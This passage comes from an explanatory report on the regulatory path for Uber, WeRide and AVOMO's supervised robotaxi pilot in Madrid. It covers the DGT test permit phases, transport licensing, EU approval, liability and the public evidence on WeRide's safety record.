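No EU or Spanish rule in force appears to ban Chinese driving technology from the road. The DGT's permit is good evidence of this, since it went to a project that uses a Chinese company's driving system. EU rules do require carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks in new models, whatever country the carmaker is from.

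In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would allow restrictions on suppliers from countries it considers a security risk, in sectors that include connected and automated vehicles. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to the proposal. A US rule issued in January 2025 goes further and bars driving software linked to China from new passenger cars, starting with the 2027 model year. If the EU adopted a similar rule, Uber and AVOMO could be barred from using their fleet's driving system.

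There are two security concerns. A fleet of vans with cameras and lidar produces a detailed, constantly updated record of a European capital, including who comes and goes at sensitive buildings. A supplier that can update the software or drive a van remotely might also be able to stop the whole fleet, by choice or under pressure from a government, and so might anyone who broke into its systems.

WeRide's published reply is general and does not mention Madrid. The company says it encrypts data, limits access to authorised staff, masks faces and number plates, and keeps data in the region where it collects them. It also says it has received no claims over data protection breaches. If WeRide applies these measures in Madrid, they answer much of the worry about video leaving Spain, but they don't address control of the vehicles.

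They also leave open what WeRide would do if the Chinese government demanded its cooperation. In the same annual report, the company warns investors that the government "may influence or intervene in our operations at any time". US regulators expect Chinese companies to disclose this risk, so the warning is not evidence that this has happened to WeRide. But it does mean a promise from the company is not enough by itself. Uber and AVOMO could offer firmer assurance by naming the data centre, publishing who can see the video and from where, and hiring an outside firm to test whether the vans accept commands or updates that nobody in Spain has approved.

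## What the national test permit allows

The permit that the DGT granted in September lets AVOMO map streets and test its twenty supervised vans on public roads for up to two years. Four days after the announcement, Otero (2026) wrote in *Confirmado* that people in Madrid could not yet order an Uber with nobody at the wheel, although her headline said that the DGT had authorised Uber's autonomous taxis.

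The permit probably belongs to the last of the DGT's three test phases, because the vehicle limits in the first two look too low for a fleet of twenty. Only the last phase lets a van run driverless. But nobody has reported which phase the permit is for, and one clause in the rules suggests an earlier one.

The DGT's *Instruction VEH 2025/07* (2025) set up the ES-AV programme and sets out the rules. They cover automated vehicles at every stage before ordinary service, from prototypes to models close to type approval. Type approval is the official certification that a vehicle model meets the rules for sale and normal use on the road. A company needs a permit even if a person does all the steering. This is probably why the vans didn't start mapping Madrid until September.

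### What an applicant has to hand in

Carmakers, developers of automated driving systems, fleet operators and testing laboratories can apply for the permit, alone or as a group. Every application must include at least one company that makes the vehicle, develops or installs the driving system, or runs the fleet. WeRide and AVOMO both meet this requirement. In Madrid, Uber only takes bookings, so it probably could not have applied alone.

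The DGT's *Guía de documentación para solicitudes de pruebas en Programa ES-AV*, a checklist for applicants, gives a good idea of what is in AVOMO's file. The applicant identifies each van by its chassis number, describes the sensors and software, and states which software version it will test. It names every safety operator, proves that each has a valid driving licence, and signs a declaration that they know the system and have had the right training. It also sends a digital map of the roads, the hours and weather in which the vans will run, a safety plan that includes cybersecurity, and an explanation of any partner companies' roles.

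The applicant must also state in the file whether it owns the vehicles, rents them or holds them in some other way. The DGT therefore almost certainly knows who owns the twenty vans, but the companies have not made this public.

AVOMO would also have had to describe its plan for the tests. The checklist's example plan starts with mapping, moves on to operation and ends with members of the public as passengers. A test permit can therefore include public rides if the phase allows them and the DGT accepts the plan. The companies' list of what they may do in Madrid doesn't include carrying passengers, so AVOMO may not have asked for permission to do so yet. Whether anyone may charge for such a ride is a separate legal question.

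The DGT has three months to decide on an application. If it kept to that deadline, AVOMO applied in June or later, around the time of the public announcement or after it. Besides checking that an application meets the requirements, the DGT weighs how much the project would help road safety, mobility and its own work on future rules. It can consult outside experts, who must sign a confidentiality agreement.

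The company can later replace a safety operator or shrink the test area by notifying the DGT and paying a fee. If it wants a larger area, the DGT first reviews how the tests have gone so far. The company must also tell the DGT what each software update changes, and the van needs another check if the update affects something the assessors examined. This could become one of the more burdensome duties, because WeRide will want to update its software often while it adapts to Madrid's roundabouts.

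### Three ways to show that the van is safe enough

Most of the file describes the project. The technical evidence is harder to produce, and the DGT accepts it in three forms.

The usual route is an independent assessment by a technical service based in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) or by a Spanish centre that the DGT has approved. The assessors examine how the van and its systems work and what could go wrong, using either an EU guide to testing automated vehicles or the DGT's own procedure. The DGT's procedure covers only phases 1 and 2, so an applicant for phase 3 needs an assessment under the EU guide.

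An applicant can instead ask the DGT to recognise a permit from another country in the European Economic Area. The vehicles, technology and tests must be similar to those planned for Spain, and the applicant sends the DGT the original permit and its supporting documents.

The third way, open only in phases 2 and 3, is an exception for projects with a significant effect on the transport system and on Spain's standing in the field. The applicant supplies an assessment of the vehicle and safety data from real operations, which may come from outside Europe. For the assessment, the DGT can, as an exception, accept the company's own declaration or a permit from a non-European authority instead of an independent examination.

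Countries outside the European Economic Area count only if they have joined the United Nations road traffic convention of 1949 or that of 1968, and if their roads, signs, traffic and accident record resemble Spain's. Mainland China has joined neither convention, so WeRide could not use its most extensive experience, from Guangzhou and Beijing, for this route. The United Arab Emirates and Switzerland have each joined at least one, so data from Abu Dhabi, Dubai or Zurich could qualify, though the DGT might not readily accept that Dubai's roads resemble those of Hortaleza.

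Nobody has reported which route AVOMO took. Recognition of another European permit looks unlikely, because the GXR had no earlier national approval in the EU, according to Awan, and WeRide's work in France and Belgium involved its small buses. A Swiss permit would not count because Switzerland is outside the European Economic Area. That leaves an independent assessment or the exceptional route. AVOMO could make a fair case for the exception, since the project is billed as Spain's first commercial robotaxi service.

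How much reassurance the permit should give depends on how AVOMO obtained it. If AVOMO used an independent assessment, outside engineers have examined the van and its safety case. If it used the exceptional route, the DGT may have relied on WeRide's figures from other countries and the company's own declaration. Either could be a reasonable basis for tests with a trained person in the driver's seat, but the exceptional route would be a much weaker basis for removing that person.

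### The three phases

The applicant proposes a phase and must justify the choice. The DGT designed phase 1 for new technology that has barely left the laboratory or the test track, phase 2 for systems that can already work over larger areas, and phase 3 for the last stage before a vehicle goes on sale or a service opens.

| | Phase 1: controlled tests | Phase 2: extensive tests | Phase 3: pre-deployment |
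|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Up to 3 | Up to 10 at the same time | More than 10 at the same time |
| Safety operator on board | Always | Always | Only if the system's design requires one |
| Who may ride | The applicant's own staff, technicians and mechanics | Outsiders too | Outsiders too, depending on the safety evidence so far |
| Where and when | Set roads and restricted hours | Wherever the system is designed to drive | Wherever the system is designed to drive |
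| Liability insurance | €5 million | €10 million | €10 million |
| Technical evidence | Independent assessment or another European permit | Any of the three ways | Any of the three ways |

A permit in any phase lasts at most two years, after which the company must apply to renew it. A company with enough experience elsewhere can ask to start in phase 2 or 3, since the phases don't have to be completed in order. To move to a higher phase later, a company must submit a new application and a full report on its tests so far.

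Phase 2 differs from phase 1 mostly in scale, but it also lets people from outside the company ride. Phase 3 changes who has to be in the van. A Level 4 system is designed not to need a safety operator, but the DGT can still require one as a condition of an individual permit.

The "first phase" of 20 vehicles that TNW reported is a stage of the companies' own plan. It cannot be the DGT's phase 1, because that phase allows at most three vehicles.

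### The safety operator is legally the driver

In every phase of the tests, the DGT treats the safety operator as the driver "for all purposes," even when the automated system is doing all the driving. If a van in Hortaleza ran a red light with the system in control, the operator in the driver's seat would presumably be fined.

Each operator must have held a licence for this type of vehicle for at least two years and must be ready to take full control at any moment. Operators must also work for the company that applied for the permit, though they may have other jobs. The company remains ultimately responsible for running the vans safely.

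The rule lets police officers and insurers know whom to deal with without first working out what the software was doing. It is harder on the operator, who has to spot a rare mistake by the software and correct it within a second or two. A court deciding on compensation or criminal blame might well consider whether the operator had any real chance to react. The DGT's instruction governs tests and doesn't settle that question.

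The van's data recorder would be important evidence in such a case. The DGT asks for one that records data from the automated driving system or, if the van has none, an event data recorder, which stores measurements from just before, during and just after a collision. The first kind is more useful because it can show whether the system or the human was driving. An event recorder might hold nothing about the red light if the van hit nobody. AVOMO must state in its application which kind the vans have, but the companies have not made this public.

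### What AVOMO has to report, and what the public can see

AVOMO must tell the DGT immediately about any collision, serious failure or serious incident, and send a detailed report within 24 hours of the event. The report includes the place and time, what the safety operator did, whether the system had detected the danger beforehand, any emergency manoeuvre, and the condition of everyone involved. The company also hands over the recorder data and at least 30 seconds of video, or other sensor data, from before the incident.

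Every six months AVOMO has to send the DGT a broader set of figures:

- how far each van drove in total, and how far with the automated system switched on
- how that distance divides between motorways, ordinary roads and city streets, between day and night, and how much of it was in bad weather
- how often the system disconnected, and why
- how often the safety operator took over or corrected what the van was about to do
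- how often a van braked or accelerated hard, made an emergency stop, or got stuck and needed someone to fetch it
- traffic offences, and encounters with police and emergency services

These figures would show how much of the driving in Madrid the system has done itself and how often a person has had to step in. But a van that spends its first months on quiet avenues will need less help than one in dense traffic, and a cautious operator will take over more often than a relaxed one. The breakdown by type of road helps account for differences between roads but not between operators.

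The first of these half-yearly reports is due in 2027. If the six months run from the announcement of the permit, they end on 10 March, and AVOMO has until about the end of April to report. If the DGT uses calendar half-years instead, the deadline is the end of January. Either deadline falls after the companies' target date for paid rides, so they could open the service before the DGT receives the first report. The DGT can ask for more data at any time, and may well do so before it agrees to anything new.

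At the end of the tests, AVOMO must also submit a final report. It adds the number and causes of collisions, the collisions the van avoided, any cybersecurity failures and, if the company has the data, a comparison with similar human-driven vehicles.

The public has no right to see most of this under the programme. The DGT calls regular publication of basic facts about each project a priority, but says only that it "may" publish them. Its list of what it could release includes the companies, the permit number, the phase, the number of vehicles, the operating domain and an extract of the main figures from the half-yearly and final reports, but not full incident reports. If one of the vans hit a parked car, the DGT would have the video within a day, but residents might learn of it only from a witness or a journalist.

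People can identify vans in the programme by a round sticker, just under ten centimetres across, that each must carry in the lower left corner of the windscreen. It shows the number plate, the permit number and a QR code that links to the DGT's page about the programme.

The DGT can suspend or revoke a permit at any time for reasons of safety or traffic flow. Its examples include a serious accident, worrying figures in a report, driving outside the permitted area, a manufacturer's recall, repeated failure to report, and a lapse in insurance. The vans would then have to stay off the road until the DGT had checked every part of the operation involved.

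### The permit of 10 September

The DGT's public register lists the Madrid permit as FVA-02/2026, according to *Madrid se prepara para los robotaxis* (Luis A., 2026). Avomo Cars, which is linked to WeRide and Uber, holds the permit, which covers 20 vehicles at Level 4.

The register lists AVOMO as the permit holder, though the publicity tends to put WeRide and Uber first. TNW quoted WeRide's finance chief counting the permit as her company's ninth for autonomous driving worldwide. If the register is complete, AVOMO answers to the DGT for the safety of the tests and for the reports, and the safety operators must work for it. No company can transfer a permit to another. If AVOMO left the project, WeRide and Uber would need a new partner and a new application, or one of them would have to apply itself. The vans would have to stop in the meantime.

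Beyond the holder, the number of vans and the level of automation, much less is public:

| Detail | What is known in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Phase | Not reported; probably phase 3 |
| Technical evidence | Not reported; an independent assessment or the exceptional route |
| Area | The Madrid region in the companies' announcement; exact roads not reported |
| Dates | Announced on 10 September 2026; without a renewal, it should end by about September 2028 |

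The register probably includes the dates, since EVMagz used it to report that Tesla's test permit runs to November 2027. It may never include the type of technical evidence, because that isn't among the items the DGT listed for publication.

The permit could cover more than the 25 square kilometres where Lamor found the vans in September. An applicant has to map the roads it wants to use, but it doesn't have to start on all of them at once. If the permit does cover a larger area, the companies can move into new districts there whenever they are ready; otherwise, they need the DGT's agreement for each extension.

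AVOMO's permit seems to be for phase 3, because it covers twenty vans and phase 2 allows only ten on the road at the same time. The companies could stay within phase 2 by running half the fleet while the other half charges, but few companies would pay for twenty vans to use only ten at a time. The DGT also appears to apply the limit to the total number of vehicles on a permit, because it can approve a request for more vehicles only up to the limit for that phase. Waymo's permit covers 16 vehicles, which would also exceed the phase 2 limit.

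It is unclear whether the Madrid pilot has a phase 2 or a phase 3 permit. The DGT reserves phase 3 for certain cases, such as systems with full or partial EU approval and projects that have already gone through an earlier phase in Spain, and assigns the rest to phases 1 and 2. On a strict reading, a van that had never driven in Spain belongs in phase 2. But the general description of phase 3 also admits systems that have been through extensive tests "or similar", and WeRide's years of service abroad could count. Xinhua also linked the safety operators in Madrid to Spanish regulation. This fits phase 2, where they are compulsory, but the DGT could also have required them as a condition of a phase 3 permit.

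Phase 3 still seems more likely, with a probability of perhaps two in three. The register should show which phase applies if the DGT publishes it there, as its rules provide for.

### Are there a hundred permitted cars?

A much larger number appeared in October, when *Robotaxis en Madrid* (Rueda, 2026) reported that the regional government had authorised up to 100 autonomous vehicles for a first stage of tests. Further down, the article describes a deployment that "could" reach 100.

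The DGT had authorised 36 vehicles, 20 for AVOMO and 16 for Waymo, according to figures from its register that Luis A. published on the same day as Rueda's article. Only the DGT can permit such tests, so the regional government cannot have authorised the other 64 of the 100 vehicles in Rueda's article. The 100 may be a ceiling that the regional government has in mind for all the companies together. Rueda also says the GXR has up to ten seats, about twice the actual number, which is another reason to prefer the register.

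Even 36 is the number of vehicles with permission to test, and tells nobody how many are on the road on a given day.

A fleet of a hundred vans would not need new rules, because phase 3 has no upper limit on vehicles. AVOMO could ask the DGT to add more vans of the same type with the same systems. The DGT can refuse, and it can cut the number if the tests go badly. If the permit is in phase 2, AVOMO would have to move to phase 3 before it could run more than ten vans at once.

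### What it would take to remove the safety operator

In phase 2, the operator has to stay. To move to phase 3, AVOMO would need to submit a final report on its tests and apply to the DGT, which could take three months to decide. If AVOMO applied on 5 December, it might not get an answer until early March.

The rules already allow driverless vans in phase 3, but this permit covers only supervised vans, so AVOMO would have to persuade the DGT to change the permit's terms. The DGT would presumably want to see that the technical evidence also applies to a van with nobody at the wheel, and that the operators in Madrid had rarely needed to take over. The permit's two-year limit leaves time for that. Nothing suggests that the companies have asked for this change yet.

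AVOMO would also have to take over some smaller practical tasks that a person in the van now handles. Every test vehicle must carry a V-16, the flashing beacon with a data connection that Spanish drivers switch on when their vehicle breaks down. With nobody on board, the company must make sure the beacon comes on, by remote control if necessary. If the van loses its own connection, the company must ensure that it either continues safely or stops safely.

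A remote safety operator would probably replace the one in the van. Luis A. writes that phase 3 requires a remote operator, but the DGT's text says only that one "may be required". The remote operator would become the legal driver and would need the same kind of licence.

The DGT's rules on remote operators are in tension. They define a remote operator as someone who does not drive, because the automated system keeps steering and braking. But they also require every safety operator, on board or remote, to be able to take full control at all times. In China, WeRide has one person for every 40 vans, and one person can hardly be ready to take full control of that many.

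The companies' costs depend on how the DGT resolves this. Under the earlier assumptions, at 21 trips a day, a trip would cost about €10 with one remote operator for every 40 vans, about €16 with one for every two, and €23 with one for each van. The last figure is the same as now, because each van would still need its own operator, in an office instead of the driver's seat.

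## What is needed before the cars can carry paying passengers

The DGT's permit lets AVOMO test its vans, but selling rides in them also requires a passenger-transport licence. An ordinary VTC licence would probably be enough for a van with a safety operator on board. AVOMO's owner already runs cars under VTC licences, but nobody has reported that any of the twenty vans has one.

Before paid driverless rides could begin, the region would probably have to change its licensing rules, the GXR would need European approval for its driving system, and the Spanish government would have to adopt a decree that has been in draft since 2024. There is no public sign that any of this had happened by early December 2026.

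### Why a test permit does not cover fares

The DGT's permit comes under traffic law, but transport law determines whether a company may carry people for money. In Spain, carrying other people for payment counts as public transport even when a private company does it, and it generally requires a licence.

The DGT would have to accept passengers in the test plan whether or not they paid. AVOMO probably wouldn't need a taxi or VTC licence to give free rides to invited guests, but it would need one if the same guests paid €12 through the Uber app.

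It is less clear whether a company may charge for rides while its vehicles are in the test programme. WFW's *Driving the future* (2025), a law firm's guide to the Spanish rules, mentions neither a permission nor a ban. It quotes the programme as covering vehicles "at any stage before entering public service". That phrase probably refers to the moment when a vehicle model is ready for ordinary use, though a strict reader could conclude that a van selling rides to the public has already entered public service and no longer qualifies. The DGT's example test plan includes public rides, so carrying the public doesn't by itself disqualify a van.

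AVOMO can probably charge fares if the DGT has accepted passengers in the test plan and each van has a transport licence. It would be sensible to get written confirmation from both the DGT and the region before the first fare.

The companies call the project a "commercial pilot", but neither the test rules nor the licensing system has a category with that name. The phrase could describe either unpaid tests by a company with a business plan or licensed rides at full price.

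### A licence for hire "with driver"

The city council licenses taxis, which can pick up passengers in the street and charge regulated fares. Holders of the region's VTC licences may take only passengers who have booked. The most relevant regional texts are Law 20/1998, which governs urban transport, and Decree 5/2024, which sets detailed rules for VTC cars.

VTC cars can still work inside the city because the Madrid region amended its law in 2022. A national decree of 2018 would otherwise have restricted them to trips between municipalities after a four-year transition. The Comunidad de Madrid's *Acceso parcial a la información*, a March 2024 reply to a request for a list of VTC licences, confirms that every licence on the list allows urban trips throughout the region. A van with such a licence could therefore carry a passenger within Hortaleza as well as from there to Alcobendas.

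The list gives a holder and a number plate for each licence, so twenty vans would need twenty licences. The obvious source is Moove Cars Group, which owns AVOMO. If it moved licences from its ordinary cars to the vans, it would lose those cars' earnings, on top of the losses already expected from supervised rides.

The transfer might not be simple, because under Spanish transport law licence holders are generally expected to run their vehicles with their own staff. The safety operators have to work for Avomo Cars, so that company would probably have to hold the licences. The vans would also need a type of registration that the region accepts for VTC cars. They have number plates, but the companies have not said whether these are ordinary or test plates.

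The bigger difficulty is in the licence's full name. VTC covers *arrendamiento de vehículos con conductor*, the hire of vehicles with a driver.

A supervised van fits this description reasonably well, because the DGT treats the safety operator as the driver during the tests. The DGT's position doesn't bind the region when it applies transport law. But the safety operator is legally responsible for how the van moves, so the objection that a person who mostly watches isn't driving looks weak. Safety operators would also have to meet whatever conditions the region sets for VTC drivers.

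A driverless van fits much less well. Under the DGT's rules a remote operator can be the legal driver, but it is hard to argue that someone in an office, perhaps watching 40 vans, comes with the car that a passenger has hired. The pending Spanish decree wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would treat the automated system as the driver only for a list of traffic rules, which doesn't cover transport licences.

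A court would probably treat a robotaxi ride as transport, because the passenger buys a trip that the company plans and carries out. A company could argue instead that it is renting out the van without a driver, which needs no transport licence in Spain, but a rental customer takes charge of the vehicle.

Using a taxi licence would run into the same obstacle. Taxi drivers in Madrid need a municipal permit, and software cannot hold one.

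Spain's parliament seems to have expected this mismatch. Article 84 of the Sustainable Mobility Law of December 2025 (Law 9/2025) requires the authorities that regulate transport licences to adapt licence conditions, where appropriate, so that operators can use automated vehicles (BOE, Spain's official gazette, *Ley de Movilidad Sostenible*, 2025). The article sets no deadline and does not itself change any licence. For urban VTC rides in Madrid, the region is responsible for most of these changes.

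### What the region and the city have done

The region has publicly supported the project, but nobody has reported a regional rule or exemption for robotaxis. Crónica Central's *Uber, WeRide y Avomo obtienen el primer permiso en España* (2026) attributes the September permit to both the DGT and the region, but only the DGT issued it.

A more recent opinion article, El Español's *La automatización de los vehículos para el sector del taxi* (2 December 2026), refers to a decision by the region to promote a pilot project. This could mean that an exemption is coming, or only that the region still supports the companies. Its headline is a demand for regulation "now" and without shortcuts, which suggests that suitable rules were not yet in place.

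The region could act fairly quickly. The regional government can amend Decree 5/2024 itself. If the obstacle is in Law 20/1998, the regional parliament would have to vote to amend it. Neither body can change national transport law.

The city council may also expect to be asked for permission. In July 2025 Tesla published a video of one of its cars using its Full Self-Driving system in central Madrid. According to WFW, Borja Carabante, who is responsible for mobility on the council, said that Tesla had neither authorisation from the DGT nor the necessary permits from the council. He did not object to controlled pilots in principle. A DGT test permit is valid nationwide and names the roads it covers, so it is doubtful that a council could add much to it. But his remarks suggest that the council believes it has a say, and nobody has reported that AVOMO has asked it for anything.

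### A possible way round: the national sandbox

Law 9/2025 also creates a scheme in which companies can try out transport services that existing rules don't cover. *Automoción y Movilidad Sostenible* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo, calls it a sandbox. The scheme is separate from ES-AV and gives priority to services with automated vehicles.

Article 64 expressly states that admission to the sandbox is not a transport licence. But each project gets a protocol, a signed agreement that sets its size, duration and safeguards and can make exceptions to the normal transport rules. A protocol for Madrid could in principle allow a limited number of paid driverless rides without the usual licence. The region would almost certainly have to cooperate, since these rules are largely regional.

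Supervised rides might not qualify for the scheme, which is for projects that current regulation doesn't cover. If a VTC licence already covers a van with a safety operator, AVOMO couldn't claim a regulatory gap until it wanted to remove the operator.

The procedure can take more than six months. A committee of experts has three months to assess an application, and the office that runs the scheme then has ten days to decide. Settling the protocol can take three more months, and signing it up to ten days. If AVOMO applied on 5 December 2026, it might not have a signed protocol until late June 2027. An application made soon after the June announcement could just about have led to a signed protocol by the end of the year, but nobody has reported that the companies applied then.

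Everyone taking part must have the risks explained to them, agree expressly, and be free to withdraw at any time, so passengers would have to do more than accept the Uber app's usual terms and conditions.

### European approval of the driving system

Vehicles in the test programme don't need type approval, but those in an ordinary driverless service would.

The relevant EU rules are in Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022. It sets the technical requirements for the automated driving systems of "fully automated" vehicles, meaning they can drive without supervision in the areas and conditions they were designed for. The manufacturer applies to the approval authority of any EU country, which examines the safety case, audits how the company manages safety and has the vehicle tested. An approval from one country is valid in the others.

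The regulation suggests a benchmark of one death per ten million hours of operation. Twenty vans running 16 hours a day would take about 86 years to reach that many hours. Testing in Madrid therefore could not show directly that the GXR meets the benchmark, and an authority would have to rely on analysis, simulation and data from other cities.

The EU's small-series rules also limit each manufacturer to 1,500 approved passenger cars of one type a year. That would cover the "hundreds" of cars planned for Madrid, but not tens of thousands if a large share of them were meant for Europe.

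The Commission has been planning to relax the limit, starting with uses other than robotaxis. In a leaked text of its *Automotive Action Plan* (March 2025), it promised to allow approval in unlimited numbers for cars with automated parking systems in 2025 and for more uses in 2026, such as freight between depots. It also promised better rules for testing on public roads before deployment. It is unclear how far the Commission has got with robotaxis, but Rueda wrote in October 2026 that Europe still had no unified rules for running Level 4 cars commercially.

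WeRide has not announced that it has received or applied for European type approval for the GXR's driving system. Approval of the underlying Farizon van would not be a substitute, because it would certify a van that a person drives. The September permit is not a substitute either, because it covers only tests.

Type approval would not by itself allow the van to work as a taxi in Madrid, because the EU regulation lets each country decide how fully automated vehicles may operate in local transport.

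### The Spanish decree that is still missing

Spain has not yet written its part of those rules into law. In 2024 the Interior Ministry published for comment a draft royal decree that would amend both the General Traffic Regulation and the General Vehicle Regulation.

The draft would allow fully automated vehicles on the road outside test programmes. The automated system would count as the driver under most traffic rules while it is switched on, and its "holder" would have to make sure that it obeys them. In Madrid the holder could be WeRide as the supplier or AVOMO as the fleet operator, depending on how the final decree defines the term. If the system reached the limits of its operating domain or broke down, the van would have to leave the carriageway and stop, unless an operator could safely take over.

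A vehicle would need European approval before it could be registered. A technical service chosen by the traffic authority would then check separately that the vehicle follows Spanish traffic rules. The GXR could pass the European tests and still have to show that it responds correctly to a flashing amber light in Hortaleza, for example. The draft does not rule out letting some companies certify their own compliance with Spanish traffic rules.

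The authority would have to publish the details in two manuals, one on safe driving and one on certification, within 24 months of the decree taking effect. If the decree took effect on 1 January 2027 and the authority used the full 24 months, the manuals would appear at the end of 2028, a few months after AVOMO's test permit runs out.

The decree is late. Its wording implied it would take effect in 2025, but when WFW asked informally that September, the DGT had no precise date for approving it. Gómez-Acebo & Pombo's bulletin, which covers the last months of 2025, lists a consultation on changing the same vehicle regulation for light personal vehicles, but no decree on automated driving. Nobody seems to have reported the decree's adoption since.

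Other preparations are also at an early stage. The BOE (2025) published a tender on 16 December 2025 for consultants to draw up a strategy on automated vehicles over 18 months, at a cost of about €142,500. Even if the work had started that day, it would run until June 2027.

### Who is liable when nobody is driving

If a driverless van ran a red light in Hortaleza and injured a cyclist, someone would have to pay the traffic fine and compensate the cyclist, and a prosecutor might investigate whether anyone had committed a crime.

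The draft decree would help with the fine, because it makes the holder of the system responsible for making sure the van follows the rules. Until Spain adopts it, the van could run driverless only as a test, and the remote operator, if the DGT required one, would be the legal driver.

Compensation is harder to settle. Spanish motor liability law makes the driver responsible for injuries unless the victim was solely to blame or the cause was outside the normal risks of driving. An employer can also be liable for a driver on its staff. With a safety operator in the van, these rules apply as usual, and AVOMO's insurer would pay. With nobody driving, there is no driver to hold responsible. The cyclist would probably still get money from the van's compulsory insurance, but the insurer, AVOMO and WeRide might then spend years arguing about who should bear the cost.

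The articles on automated vehicles in Law 9/2025 don't fill this gap. The law does require the company running a sandbox trial to compensate participants if it broke the protocol, failed to warn of a risk or was at fault. It also presumes that any injury during the trial came from taking part in it, so an injured passenger doesn't have to prove the connection. But a passenger hurt by a technical fault that the company had disclosed and could not have prevented might have to rely on ordinary motor insurance.

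The cyclist could also claim that the driving system was defective. A new EU product liability directive makes clear that software counts as a product, so an injured person wouldn't have to prove that its maker was careless. The directive applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, so the vans already in Madrid probably come under the older rules, which are less clear about software.

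Criminal liability depends on what a particular person did. If a car has no driver, prosecutors would have to show that an engineer, a manager or a remote operator had been negligent, and the companies would hold most of the evidence.

### A clear path for tests and a long one to market

*El taxi sin conductor llega a Madrid* (Caba Díaz, 2026), an article about Waymo's plans, described the DGT's framework for testing and safe deployment as clear. A month earlier, Lamor had reported a DGT warning that reaching the market would take a long time.

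The two statements are compatible. Companies that want to test in Spain know where to apply, what to submit and how long the DGT has to answer, but they do not yet know which transport licence they would need to sell driverless rides or what their cars must do to satisfy the Spanish certifier. According to Luis A., the September announcement by the three companies in Madrid made the end-of-year target conditional on reaching the necessary operational and regulatory milestones.

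The DGT's warning most plausibly concerns the driverless market. Paid rides with a safety operator could start within weeks if AVOMO has the licences and the DGT has agreed to let the cars carry passengers. The companies may have arranged both without announcing it. Paid driverless rides look unlikely before late 2027 even if the sandbox works well, and could take considerably longer if they have to wait for the decree and its manuals.

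| Permission | Who grants it | Needed for | Obtained by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test permit for 20 supervised vans | DGT | All driving now | Yes, announced on 10 September |
| Passengers in the test plan | DGT | Any rides during the tests | Not reported |
| VTC licence for each van | Comunidad de Madrid | Paid rides with a safety operator | Not reported |
| City council permit | Ayuntamiento de Madrid | Unclear whether the project needs one | Not reported |
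| Test permit without a safety operator on board | DGT | Driverless tests | No |
| Licence or exemption for hire without a driver | Comunidad de Madrid, or a sandbox protocol | Paid driverless rides | No known rule or exemption |
| Type approval of the driving system | Approval authority of any EU country | Ordinary driverless service | Not reported |
| Certificate of compliance with Spanish traffic rules | Technical service chosen by the traffic authority | Ordinary driverless service | No; the decree is still a draft |

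## What is known about how safely the cars drive

Too little information is public to tell whether WeRide's cars crash more or less often than human drivers. The company has carried paying passengers in Abu Dhabi with no safety operator on board for just over a year. But it doesn't appear to publish how many crashes its cars have had or how far they have driven, and both figures are needed to calculate a crash rate.

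Waymo publishes both, and its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same American cities. This is good evidence about Waymo's system, but it is almost no evidence about WeRide's. The Madrid pilot is too small to make up for the missing figures. Even if its twenty vans drove for a year without hurting anyone, that would not show whether they were safer than the average driver.

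### From supervised to driverless rides in Abu Dhabi and Dubai

In Abu Dhabi it took just under a year to get from the first supervised rides on Uber to driverless ones. Future Transport-News' *WeRide Uber launch fully driverless Robotaxi operations in Abu Dhabi* gives the dates:

| Date | What changed | Months since the first Uber rides |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | WeRide robotaxis join the Uber app, with a safety operator on board | 0 |
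| July 2025 | The service covers about half of the city's core areas | 7 |
| October 2025 | WeRide has a federal permit for driverless paid rides | 10 |
| 26 November 2025 | Driverless paid rides start on Yas Island | 11 |

Besides the federal permit, the service needed the emirate's Integrated Transport Centre to license WeRide and the local fleet operator, Tawasul, according to Uber. Tawasul's role resembles AVOMO's in Madrid. The driverless cars started in a much smaller area than the supervised ones, on Yas Island, a resort district outside the city centre.

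By the time it launched driverless rides in Abu Dhabi, WeRide had spent a year on Uber there and had run supervised robotaxis on Yas Island with a local partner since 2021. It also had driverless services in Beijing and Guangzhou (Poddar, 2025, *Uber taps WeRide to power its latest driverless expansion in Abu Dhabi*). WeRide has no comparable local experience in Madrid. Even at Abu Dhabi's pace, a supervised launch at the end of December 2026 would not lead to driverless rides until about December 2027.

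WeRide moved faster in Dubai, where about three months passed between the first public rides and paid driverless ones. It could reuse much of what it had learned in Abu Dhabi, so Dubai's timeline is a better guide to a second Spanish city than to Madrid.

By November 2026 the service reached the main parts of both city centres. WeRide also described itself as Uber's largest self-driving partner outside the United States by number of driverless robotaxis on the app. Much of this record is recent, because the Middle Eastern fleet grew by half between July and October.

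WeRide gives fleet sizes and ride counts more readily than distances. In its results, it reported more than 20,000 automated rides by the end of September, apparently in Switzerland, where it works with the national railway. If those rides averaged three kilometres, they would total about 60,000 kilometres, and most human drivers cover that distance without injuring anyone.

### Signs of safety that fall short of a crash rate

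A quick news search found no reports of crashes involving WeRide's robotaxis. This is weak evidence of safety, because news outlets would seldom report a minor collision or a stuck vehicle, and the companies have little reason to publicise one.

American crash records are also little help in judging WeRide's safety. Companies there have to report crashes of automated cars to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) sorted 736 of these crashes by company, but grouped every company except Waymo, Cruise and Zoox under "other", so it has no separate figure for WeRide. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

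The permits are better evidence. Authorities in several cities have let WeRide remove the safety operator, presumably after seeing data that the public has not. A permit shows that the authority was satisfied, but not how many crashes the cars had had or how many the authority would have accepted.

Insurers may also have useful figures. In November WeRide announced a global insurance programme with Allianz Insurance Singapore and the Chinese insurer Ping An as its first partners (Leggett, 2026, *WeRide unveils insurance partnership for autonomous vehicles*). An insurer's willingness to cover a fleet is mildly reassuring, though the insurer can protect itself by charging a high premium. Claims data would be better evidence of safety. In a study of Waymo's claims over 25 million miles, researchers found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. WeRide's insurers could eventually publish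 similar figures.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, about 180 instead of about 1,020, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

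The count of Waymo's own crashes comes from its reports to NHTSA. The human figure is an estimate, and Waymo builds it in four steps:

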